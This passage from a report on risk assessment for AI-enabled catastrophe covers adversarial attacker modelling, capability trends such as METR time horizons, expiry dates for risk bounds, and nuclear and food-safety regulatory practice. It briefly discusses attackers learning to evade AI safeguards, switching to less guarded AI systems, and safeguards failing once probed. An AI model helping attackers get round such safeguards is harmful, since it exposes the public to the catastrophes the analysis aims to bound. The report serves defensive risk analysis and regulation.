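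Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do research of their own. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker with two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. Defenders can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or split their budget and reduce the deaths from both to 200,000. The attacker only wants to succeed, so with no further information they will choose B. But they may be able to find out beforehand whether a plan will work. The example's numbers imply these expected deaths:

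| Defence | Attacker can't test either plan | Attacker can test B | Attacker can test both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| All on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who assumes that the attacker will choose B spends the whole budget on stopping B. This is best only if the attacker can't learn more. When the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend the defence whose worst result is least bad, which here means splitting the budget.

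Counting attempts would mislead the defender into thinking that the case in the last column has the lowest risk, because there is a 28% chance that the attacker finds that neither plan will work and doesn't attack. However, the chance of a successful attack in that case is 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker can't test anything. The attacker's research prevents attacks that would have failed anyway.

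Past data can mislead in a similar way. In another of their invented examples, elite and ordinary attackers have used two types of attack, with these success rates:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Total | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups do better with type B, but a defender who sees only the totals would strengthen defences against type A and expect any attackers who moved to type B to fail nine times in ten. If all attackers switched to type B and each group kept its success rate with that type, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to about 49%. The example doesn't explain why elite attackers have nearly always chosen type A, which works less often for them. Whatever kept them away from type B, such as its cost, might continue to do so.

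In a letter, Ezell objected that intelligence analysts do take account of what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts can't take account of something only the attacker knows. Ezell also complained that toy examples don't prove that the alternatives would work in a full assessment. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about that, but it doesn't show their own methods would work in a full assessment with 28 agents and 17 stages.

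As Ezell and colleagues argue, a defender who knows that the attacker can test plan B, but not what the test will show, can correctly give plan A a 40% chance and plan B 60%. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn. Analysts make a mistake if they leave this out, or if they keep the same probabilities after the defences change. The second mistake is especially likely with a bound on AI risk, because developers will often recalculate the bound to show how much a new safeguard has helped.

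### Calculating what an attacker will choose

David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks introduced adversarial risk analysis in 2009 as a way to derive the probabilities of an opponent's choices. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial risk analysis*, describe it as an alternative to game theory in which the analyst solves the problem from the opponent's point of view. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, apply it to a defender and an attacker. In outline, the defender's analyst:

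1. Lists the possible attacks and defences.
2. Chooses probability distributions for how much the attacker values each result, how likely the attacker thinks each attack is to succeed, and which defence the attacker expects.
3. Draws a value from each distribution and finds the attack that would then look best to the attacker.
4. Repeats the draw many times and counts how often each attack comes out best.

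If plan B comes out best in 70% of the draws, the analyst gives it a probability of 70%. That makes the attacker's choice an output, as the 2008 review recommended, but the analyst now needs a different set of inputs. Rios and Rios Insua give an example where the government either puts undercover marshals on flights or doesn't, and terrorists either try to hijack a plane or don't. Even this takes eight tables of numbers, some of them about what terrorists think the government wants. The attacker's expectations about the defender depend on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on without end. Rios and Rios Insua follow this chain until they run out of information, then assume as little as possible about the next level and check whether that assumption affects the answer.

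An older shortcut by Paté-Cornell and Guikema makes the probability of each attack proportional to its value for the attacker. In Brown and Cox's example, the attacker would then choose plan B with a probability of two thirds. Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker who wants the best result would choose the best plan every time.

The two-route example shows how much depends on the attackers' aims. Suppose they want the highest chance of success per dollar. At first, they choose route 2 if it costs them less than 50 times as much as route 1, because an attempt by route 2 is 50 times as likely to succeed. After defenders strengthen their defences against route 1, that threshold rises to 500 times. The ratio of route 2's cost to route 1's differs between attackers, and the original nine-to-one split shows that it is below 50 for one in ten. Attackers with a ratio between 50 and 500 will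 switch to route 2, but the split doesn't show how many of them there are. If they make up half of all attackers, 60% will end up on route 2 and the average chance of success will be about 0.03. If they make up a twentieth, the average will be about 0.008.

Suppose instead that attackers subtract the cost of an attempt from its expected value to them. They then choose route 2 when its extra cost is less than 4.9% of what a success is worth. After the change, this threshold rises only to 4.99%, so hardly anyone switches. Both accounts of what attackers want fit the original behaviour, but their predictions differ by up to a factor of ten.

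Adversarial risk analysis gives a best estimate, not an upper bound. To get a bound, the analyst would have to repeat the calculation for every plausible set of the attacker's aims and beliefs and take the highest result.

### Assuming the worst

A worst-case game avoids the question of aims by assuming that the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. In the simplest version, the defender moves first, and the attacker sees the defence and picks the most harmful response. The defender looks for:

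min over defences d of [max over attacks a of L(d, a)]

Here L is the expected loss from each combination. The analyst needs the attacker's resources, a complete list of both sides' options, and the loss from every combination. One of the National Research Council's proposed models adds a third move, in which defenders respond to the attack with whatever they have already paid for.

In Brown and Cox's example, suppose the attacker can see the defences but can't test either plan. If the defender spends the whole budget on stopping B, the attacker switches to A and expected deaths are 300,000. If the defender spends it all on stopping A, the attacker chooses B and expected deaths are 600,000. Splitting the budget limits expected deaths to 120,000.

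An attacker with a different aim can do at most the same damage, so a mistake about aims can't push the true loss above this bound. DHS was right that the assumption is unrealistic. This matters for a ranking, because it could direct money towards attacks that no terrorist would manage to plan, but it is less of a fault in an upper bound. The National Academies chapter says the committee's approach would give a conservative estimate.

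The bound depends on what the attacker knows. With a split budget, expected deaths are 144,000 if the attacker can test plan B first, which is more than the "worst case" of 120,000. A safe bound has to assume that attackers can discover anything discoverable before they act. It also has to include every attack they could choose, because an unlisted route invalidates the bound from a worst-case game, as it does the bound from a p-box.

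Many game models give the two sides separate aims and solve for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side could gain by changing only its own. These models need much more information. The standard version assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, which Rios and Rios Insua consider unrealistic when opponents are trying to hide them. If the analyst is wrong about the attacker's aims, the model may predict the wrong attack and underestimate the loss. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) compares event trees, game theory and several other methods on a single problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material.

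The worst-case game is the best of these methods for bounding catastrophe risk when the main attack routes are known. Adversarial risk analysis is more useful for deciding which defence to fund, because it can account for attacks that are possible but unattractive to the attacker.

### Attackers who use AI

Jackson and colleagues say that established frameworks for cyber risk were designed for human attackers with fairly stable characteristics and don't account for AI systems that carry out attacks themselves. The AI risk models described earlier only partly account for how attackers and defenders respond to each other. The nine cyber risk models assume that the AI's safeguards don't reduce risk, so attackers who learn to evade those safeguards can't make the estimates too low. But each scenario has a fixed series of steps, so the models don't account for attackers switching to another kind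 of attack.

Safeguards on AI systems have often failed once people had time to look for weaknesses, so a failure rate from one round of testing may not last. The invented example from the first section has a related weakness. Its upper bound of 10⁻⁵ a year assumes that defences fail at most 2% of the time. That could mean that every target's defences fail one time in fifty, or that two targets in a hundred have no working defences at all. For an actor who chooses at random, the two cases are the same. An actor who can identify the undefended targets will succeed every time, and the upper bound becomes:

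0.05 × 0.01 × 1 = 5 × 10⁻⁴

This is five times the limit, although the 2% average is correct. The AI system would pass only if fewer than about 18% of capable actors could find those targets.

Waiting has the same effect as searching. Brown and Cox point out that if the chance of success varies from day to day, an attacker who waits for a good day will succeed more often than one who doesn't. If defences are down on one day in fifty and an attacker can tell which day it is, the 2% average is again a poor guide to the risk. Exercises meant to test this step should therefore let the attackers choose the target and the time. A hundred and fifty failed attacks on randomly chosen targets would support the average but not a bound on the risk from attackers who can make those choices.

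Attackers can also switch to a different AI. Suppose a developer adds a safeguard that cuts attackers' chance of getting past the bottleneck from 0.01 to 0.001. The upper bound on the probability of catastrophe from that system falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶. But if the same attackers can switch to another company's AI, where their chance is 0.008, the upper bound for catastrophe from either system falls only to about 8 × 10⁻⁶. The developer's figure is correct for its own product, but a regulator who added up such improvements across the industry would overstate how much safer the public had become.

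Attackers' reactions can also help defenders. Brown and Cox note that deterrence matters a great deal against people, though it has no place in a risk assessment for a machine. If a visible defence persuaded half of all capable actors to give up, the chance of an attempt in the example would fall from 0.05 to about 0.025. An analyst should lower an upper bound to reflect deterrence only with evidence that those actors would stop rather than look elsewhere.

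Publishing a detailed risk estimate could affect what attackers do. A table of pathways with a failure rate for each defence would help a regulator check the bound, but would also help an attacker choose a pathway. Jackson and colleagues call for tiered disclosure, in which some readers see more than others. Outside experts would still need access to the full list of pathways, since they are the most likely to notice a missing one.

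## Capabilities that change after the estimate is made

An attacker who can't get past a defence today may succeed in a few months with a better AI. The analyst in the invented example ruled this out by assuming that AI capabilities stay constant. Statisticians call a process stationary if its probabilities stay the same over time. Rolling a die is stationary, since a six is as likely next year as today. The probability that AI helps someone cause a catastrophe is non-stationary, because it depends on what AI can do, which tools people connect to it and how many people know how to use it.

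A bound applies, at best, to one AI system at one time. If a developer calculates an upper bound of 10⁻⁵ a year on the probability of catastrophe in January and releases a more capable successor in April, that bound doesn't apply to the successor. It could also become out of date for the original system if that system is given better tools.

### How fast AI has been changing

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by the length of the tasks an AI can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the AI attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve showing how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities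 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached 27 hours, on a new set of harder tasks.

METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy. METR (2026) explained in February that the tasks behind its original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Harder tests are expensive, since timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. This is a particular problem for upper bounds, because an analyst who wants to show that an AI system can't do something needs a test that the system fails.

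ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best AI systems scored under 1%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November, both on the standard setup. In March, an analyst could reasonably have given a very low probability to any step that required an AI to find its way around an unfamiliar environment, but that estimate would have been out of date within six months.

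An AI's capabilities also depend on the software around it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. At the same effort setting, it scored 98.6% with software that also preserved its reasoning between requests. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a special setup. Better software can therefore invalidate a bound even if the AI itself does not change.

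A third measure, pretraining loss, shows how badly an AI predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. In November, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its AIs, measured on the company's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

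### Drift, a change of slope and a new pathway

The simplest kind of change is drift in an input, which doesn't require changing the structure of the risk model. Suppose new tests show that help from the AI system gets an actor past the bottleneck up to 2% of the time instead of 1%. The analyst puts 0.02 into the same formula, and the upper bound doubles to 2 × 10⁻⁵.

A change of slope is harder to handle because it makes forecasts of the inputs wrong. Time horizons that double every seven months grow 3.3-fold in a year, while those that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold. If the doubling time shortens from seven months to 3.6, a forecast based on the old trend is too low by a factor of three after one year and nine after two. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had already put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and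 135 in 2025. An analyst can put a range on the slope, but the assumption that future slopes will resemble past ones is part of the risk model's structure. A range based on OpenAI's losses before 2026 would not have included a slope seven times as steep.

It is also hard to tell whether a new slope will last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research at once. If so, the fast fall in loss may be a temporary catch-up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used little test data.

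According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR now says that loss has been falling four to ten times faster, depending on how one fits the trend. But METR found no matching break in its own broad capability index or Epoch AI's. One possible reason is that AIs also differ in how well they use long outputs to work through a problem, which loss doesn't measure.

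Loss can also fail to reflect progress. It barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later AI was far more capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches an AI to solve problems and write code. An analyst who tracked only loss would have seen little reason to update a bound in that time.

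The cause of a speed-up in AI progress affects what to expect next. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports the main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026): capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. If that is right, the trend could keep getting steeper. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a series begun in 2024), suggests a different explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same one-off benefit later, in which case its new trend could continue without getting steeper. This history also shows that an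 industry-wide trend can be a poor guide to one developer's next AI system.

A new ability can also open a pathway that the risk model doesn't contain. In the example, only capable actors can cause a catastrophe. Suppose an update lets the AI system run a whole attack for someone with no relevant skills, and there is a 50% chance each year that such a person tries. Even if the other two probabilities stay the same, the new pathway has an upper bound of:

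0.5 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 10⁻⁴

That alone equals the regulator's limit, and adding the original pathway pushes the total over it. Updating the numbers in the old formula would miss this, because its first step counts only capable actors. A good forecast of a general measure wouldn't reveal the date either. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

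### Working out an expiry date

An analyst can estimate how long the margin between a bound and a limit will last. In the example, the upper bound is a tenth of the limit. Suppose that risk rises in proportion to the time horizon, though nobody has shown that it does. The margin runs out when the time horizon has grown tenfold, which takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings. That is about 12 months if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or 23 months if it doubles every seven.

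More generally, if the limit is m times the bound, the time horizon doubles every T months and risk grows as the time horizon to the power k, then:

months until the bound reaches the limit = T × log₂(m) / k

| How risk grows with the time horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| As its square root (k = 0.5) | 24 months | 47 months |
| In proportion (k = 1) | 12 months | 23 months |
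| As its square (k = 2) | 6 months | 12 months |
| As its cube (k = 3) | 4 months | 8 months |

The steeper relations are plausible because capability can affect several steps at once. If doubling the time horizon doubles both the chance of getting past the bottleneck and the chance that defences fail, the risk quadruples and k is 2. If it also doubles the chance that somebody tries, k is 3.

A bound also expires sooner if capabilities start growing faster. Suppose the analyst assumes that risk is proportional to the time horizon and that the time horizon doubles every seven months, and so sets the bound to expire in 23 months. If the doubling time falls to 3.6 months half a year later, the margin will run out about 15 months after the estimate was made.

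These dates show when the annualized risk at that moment reaches the limit. An approval that lasts a year also has to allow for growth during the year. If the rate rises exponentially to ten times its starting value over the year, the probability for the whole year is (10 − 1) / ln 10, or about 3.9, times what the starting rate implies. With a tenfold margin, a one-year approval would have to begin within about five months of the estimate to keep that year's risk within the limit.

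If risk is proportional to the time horizon, errors in measuring it have a limited effect on the expiry date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but moved the doubling time by less than 10%. A tenfold increase is still tenfold if every time horizon is wrong by the same factor, so only the change in doubling time would affect the expiry date of 12 months, moving it by about a month.

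With a threshold, the same error matters a great deal. Suppose the bottleneck is a project that would take a skilled person 100 hours, and the AI system is little help until its time horizon reaches that length. Starting from 27 hours, it would get there in about seven months at the current pace. If the true starting point is 2.3 times higher, it would take two and a half months, and if it is 2.3 times lower, 11 months. If the chance of getting past the bottleneck then jumps from 0.01 to 0.5, the upper bound becomes:

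0.05 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 5 × 10⁻⁴

This is five times the limit. An analyst who recalculated the bound every month would have seen no increase until the jump.

The threshold date is also uncertain because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that, of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. An AI system might therefore manage a particular 100-hour project well before its time horizon reaches 100 hours, or well after.

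Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal steps in ability, which also affects attempts to extrapolate a risk model's measured error to future AI systems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The difference came mostly from tasks lasting two to 30 minutes, which were all about equally hard for AIs. Outside that range, each doubling of task length added a similar amount of difficulty, so the problem may be smaller for today's AIs.

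### Evidence against simple extrapolation

Extrapolating a trend can produce forecasts that are too low or too high. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, up from five for the previous leader. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, raised the forecast to over 100 hours. By November, the longest time horizon was 27 hours, close to the January forecast and well below the revised one. The comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks by then. The Opus 4.6 estimate that prompted the revision was also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

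*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicts that progress will slow from its current pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up so much of the computing budget that developers can no longer scale it up as quickly.

Even if scores keep rising, real-world effects may lag behind. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, which is unusual in real work. AIs did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In the November update, METR also asked AIs to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI found faster progress on three of the four measures it examined, but those three mostly covered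 programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

Jackson and colleagues argue that better benchmark scores don't translate directly into harm, because an attack also depends on people, targets and circumstances. An attacker can check at once whether a piece of malware runs, but may wait months to learn whether an operation has stayed secret. Longer time horizons might therefore raise the probability of some steps of an attack much more than others. This is a good reason to doubt that risk grows as fast as the time horizon, but it isn't enough to justify a later expiry date for an upper bound, because Kinniment and colleagues found that AIs are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

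### Keeping a bound up to date

Most AI risk models describe one likely attack against one set of defences at a single point in time. Jackson and colleagues describe ways to build change over time into a model's structure, such as giving each variable a separate value for each period. This requires many more inputs and adds uncertainty. The alternative is to keep the model simple and redo it often, which is difficult in a field short of resources.

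At a minimum, analysts should publish every bound with its date, the version of the AI, the software around it and the evaluations they relied on. If they add an expiry date, readers will know when to stop using the bound, but capabilities may change before then. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate an AI and doesn't evaluate all of them, so a bound may rely on results for an older AI.

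Participants at the workshop on AI risk modelling also recommended a record of the assumptions behind each input, with the evidence for each one and how confident the analysts are in it. When news arrives, the people who maintain the risk model can then see which assumptions it affects. For the invented example, part of the record might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | When to reconsider it |
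|---|---|---|---|
| At most a 5% chance a year that a capable actor tries | Incident records and threat intelligence | Low | Investigators report a new kind of attack campaign |
| The AI system's help works at most 1% of the time | Trial with the January version | Medium | The developer releases a better version, or users build better tools |
| Defences fail at most 2% of the time | Exercises on a simulated network | Medium | A real attack gets through |
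| Only capable actors can cause a catastrophe | Expert judgement | Low | Novices complete a whole attack in a trial |
| Risk grows in proportion to the time horizon | None | Very low | Trials at two capability levels show a different relation |

Such a record is useful only if the people who keep it can see the evidence. Jackson and colleagues suggest monitoring incident databases, threat intelligence and logs of how attackers use AI, but developers control many of those logs. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell that an assumption has failed.

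Participants didn't agree on how often to update risk models, but they generally thought that important new evidence should prompt an update and that a fixed schedule alone was not enough. Suitable triggers include a significantly more capable AI, a new kind of attack, a new evaluation result or the failure of a central assumption. With only a fixed schedule, a bound can stay in use for months after it has become wrong, or people can waste effort updating a model when nothing has changed.

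Triggers for recalculating a bound can miss gradual change. If the rule is to recalculate whenever a release doubles the time horizon, five releases that each increase it by half would raise it 7.6-fold without prompting a recalculation. Developers should therefore compare each release with the version that the bound covers, not with the previous release. They also need to give the bound an expiry date in case an important change goes unnoticed.

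Pretraining loss could serve as an early trigger, because developers can measure it before later training begins. Pachocki has proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A limit on loss alone would miss improvements from reinforcement learning, so developers would still need to test the finished AI system.

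Analysts can also test their own forecasts by recording ranges for the next few evaluation results when they publish a bound, then counting how many results fall inside. One result is rarely strong evidence. The interval for Opus 4.6, for example, was compatible with anything from almost no improvement on the previous leader's five hours to a 13-fold improvement. Several misses in the same direction are better evidence that the trend is wrong, and a good reason to bring the expiry date forward. A run of accurate forecasts would support the analyst's view of AI progress, but it wouldn't validate the probability of catastrophe, since short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

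## Reporting the bound and deciding how much weight it can bear

The analyst in the invented example now has several upper bounds on the annual probability of catastrophe, from one in 100,000 to one in five, and busy readers will remember only one of them. If the summary gives the first figure alone, they will take it for the total risk, even if a later chapter lists the assumptions. The IPCC's experience with sea-level rise shows how easily a caveat gets lost once it is separated from the number. The summary should therefore keep the two together:

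> The annual probability of catastrophe by this pathway is at most one in 100,000 if there is at most one attempt a year, a catastrophe needs all three steps, and the steps are independent. If attempts are more frequent, the probability could be as high as one in 250. The analysis does not show that the AI system meets the limit of one in 10,000.

A one-page reporting sheet can hold the rest.

| Item | Entry for the invented example |
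|---|---|
| Subject | The January version of the AI system, with its tools and safeguards, for one year |
| Limit | 10⁻⁴ a year |
| Range within the risk model | 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Range across structures | 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4 × 10⁻³, if either the original structure or its rival is right |
| Reserve | 5 × 10⁻⁴: a 5% chance that the true risk is above both ranges, times an average risk of 1% in that case. Judgement only |
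| Upper figure with the reserve | About 4.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Untested parts | How often people try; whether other pathways exist; whether the steps are independent (if not, the rival's upper end is 0.2) |
| Attackers | They choose targets at random and don't switch pathways. If they could find undefended targets, the original bound would be 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Expiry | The original bound lapses after 12 months if current trends continue, or as soon as the AI system or its tools change |
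| Conclusion | The analysis does not show whether the AI system meets the limit |

Readers can check the rows against each other. The reserve assumes an average risk of 1% if both structures are too low, but the row on untested parts allows for 20%. Using 20% instead would raise the upper figure to about 1.4% a year. The analyst may have good reasons for using 1%, and the regulator can ask for them.

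It also helps to state what would have to be true for the AI system to meet the limit. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of at most 0.01 × 0.02, the system meets it as long as capable actors make no more than one attempt every two years on average. A specialist in terrorism or cybercrime can dispute that rate without understanding p-boxes.

### How a nuclear regulator treats a low number

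The operator of a US nuclear plant can use a risk estimate to support a request to change how the plant works. NRC staff examine the estimate more closely the nearer it comes to the limit, as Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) explain in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*.

| Average estimate compared with the limit | What NRC staff do |
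|---|---|
| Lower by a factor of about ten or more | Usually accept a qualitative argument that uncertainty doesn't affect the decision, and don't audit the risk model |
| Lower by less than that, but not close | Look harder at what peer reviewers found; an audit is unlikely |
| Slightly above or below | Expect extra protective measures, and probably audit the risk model |
| Clearly higher | Normally refuse, unless the change makes the plant safer overall |

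The invented bound is a tenth of the limit, so it would just qualify for the lightest review. Copying this rule for AI would be a mistake, because a risk model that leaves out a pathway produces a lower number and would therefore receive less scrutiny.

The NRC can safely use the rule because its staff also check whether the risk model covers everything the decision depends on. If the operator has left out a hazard, it can try to show that even the worst credible outcome would barely change the result. An outcome counts as credible if relevant experts could believe it and it has a sound technical basis. By the same standard, an AI developer that left out biological weapons would have to show that the worst credible outcome involving them would barely change its result, even if data were scarce.

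The operator must also vary each relevant assumption to see whether the result comes close to the limit. If it does, the assumption is "key" and the operator must justify it. In the invented example, the number of attempts is a key assumption.

Operators can skip this work where there is a consensus model. Such a model has a published, peer-reviewed basis, the relevant experts widely use it, and the NRC has accepted it for the same purpose. If two supposed consensus models give different results, neither qualifies. No AI risk model comes close to this standard, and Jackson and colleagues report that there isn't even agreement on which current methods are best.

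A low number also satisfies only one of the NRC's five principles for such decisions. Another requires the change to comply with existing regulations, and the other three guard against unforeseen failures. The plant must keep its safety margins, someone must monitor its performance after the change, and there must still be defence in depth. This means having several layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't cause an accident. For an AI system, the layers might be checks on who can use it, monitoring of what they do with it, and defences at the likely targets. These layers provide depth only if they fail for different reasons. If the AI system could help an attacker get past all three, they would in effect be a single layer.

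### Uncertainties without a number

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has stricter rules for describing what an estimate leaves out. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) tells EFSA's experts to include as many uncertainties as possible in the probability. If some remain, the result is conditional on whatever the experts assumed about them. Experts who make no explicit assumption about a missing factor usually assume implicitly that it has no effect.

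They also forbid experts to call an unquantified uncertainty "negligible", "minor" or "unlikely". An expert who can justify such a word knows something about the size of the effect and should include it in the probability, at least roughly. Under this rule, an AI developer could not dismiss unlisted pathways as "remote" while claiming that nobody can estimate them. It would have to include a reserve for them or admit that it has no upper bound on the total risk.

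According to EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis*, experts should record where each unquantified uncertainty enters, what causes it, how it affects the result (but not how much), why it is hard to quantify, what they assumed about it and how someone could reduce it. For dependence between the steps in the invented example, the entry might read:

A skilled actor may be better at both the second and third steps, which would raise the risk. The calculation assumes no such effect, and nobody has tested the steps together. A trial in which the same people attempt both steps could measure it.

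Benford and colleagues also suggest how to add a leftover uncertainty to an existing probability. Experts can ask how far the true answer might be from the one they calculated, without having to list every other possible model. People who do this tend to stay too close to the first number, so the experts should make an initial judgement, challenge it by discussing what could make a larger adjustment necessary, and revise it if necessary. The same steps would suit a discussion of the reserve. If the experts don't know how the leftover uncertainty depends on the other uncertainties, Benford and colleagues recommend probability bounds analysis.

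When a decision-maker wants a yes or no answer, EFSA's experts first agree with the decision-maker on how close to 0% or 100% a probability must be to count as practically certain. If the result is not that close, the experts report that they cannot reach a conclusion. AI regulators need this third option too. If they could only choose "pass" or "fail", the hypothetical AI system would pass on its first range and fail on its second, and neither verdict would be justified.

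EFSA's rule that reports needn't mention "unknown unknowns" would work badly for AI. Benford and colleagues say this is because unknown unknowns affect all science. Leaving them out is reasonable when the question is whether a familiar kind of food additive is safe. But in AI risk estimates, the unlisted pathways may account for most of the risk, and a reader who sees no mention of them may assume the bound includes them.

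### Matching the evidence to the decision

A risk model can be good enough for one decision and useless for another. A National Academies report on computer simulation says that a model's intended use determines how accurate it must be, and that a model can predict one quantity well and another badly. For example, engineers may know the average stress in a structure much better than the maximum stress, which is what breaks it. An AI risk model could similarly be right about average yearly losses from cybercrime and wrong about the chance of a catastrophe.

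The American Society of Mechanical Engineers turned this idea into a procedure in V&V 40, its 2018 standard for computer models of medical devices. Analysts state the question they want to answer and how the model will help answer it. They then rate how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence, and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The higher the two ratings, the more evidence they need that the model is credible. For example, a simulation that supplements laboratory tests of an implant needs less validation than one that replaces them.

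A bound that a regulator uses to approve an AI system would get close to the highest rating on both counts, because a wrong decision could be catastrophic and there is no record of past catastrophes to rely on instead. No available evidence is strong enough for that use, so the practical option is to rely on the bound less. For example, the developer could first release the system to a few supervised users, so that the decision is based partly on what happens there.

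Paté-Cornell's 1996 scale helps to show what sort of result an analyst has produced. It has six levels: only the identification of a hazard (Level 0), a worst case (1), a plausible upper bound (2), a best estimate (3), a full probability distribution (4) and a family of risk curves (5). A decision may not need a high level. For example, if the worst case is acceptable, nobody has to estimate its probability.

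Multiplying the upper ends of three ranges, as in the invented example, gives a Level 2 result, no matter how advanced the software is. Such bounds are hard to compare because nobody knows how cautious each one is. If one AI system has an upper bound of 10⁻⁵ and another has 10⁻⁴, the second may be more dangerous, or its analyst may just have been more cautious. Reporting a separate result for each structure comes closer to Level 5.

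Bounds that can't show whether an AI system meets a limit are often recommended for ranking safeguards instead. That is reasonable for safeguards that act on the same pathway, but missing pathways can reverse other rankings. Suppose safeguard A cuts the annual risk from the only listed pathway by 90%, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, while safeguard B cuts the risk from every pathway by 10%. In the risk model, A lowers the risk nine times as much as B. But if an unlisted pathway has an annual probability of 10⁻³, B lowers the total risk by about 10⁻⁴, roughly 11 times as much as A does.

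| Use of the bound | What has to be right | Is the invented bound good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test next | The main steps and the rough width of each range | Yes. It shows that better records of attempts would help |
| Ranking safeguards on one pathway | Their effects on that pathway, including how attackers react | Yes, if both structures give the same order |
| Ranking a narrow safeguard against a broad one | All the important pathways | No |
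| Showing that the AI system exceeds the limit | The lower end for at least one pathway | No. The lower end is far below the limit |
| Showing that the AI system meets the limit | Every pathway, the structure and the upper ends | No |

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice or show compliance another way. The rules took effect in August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later.

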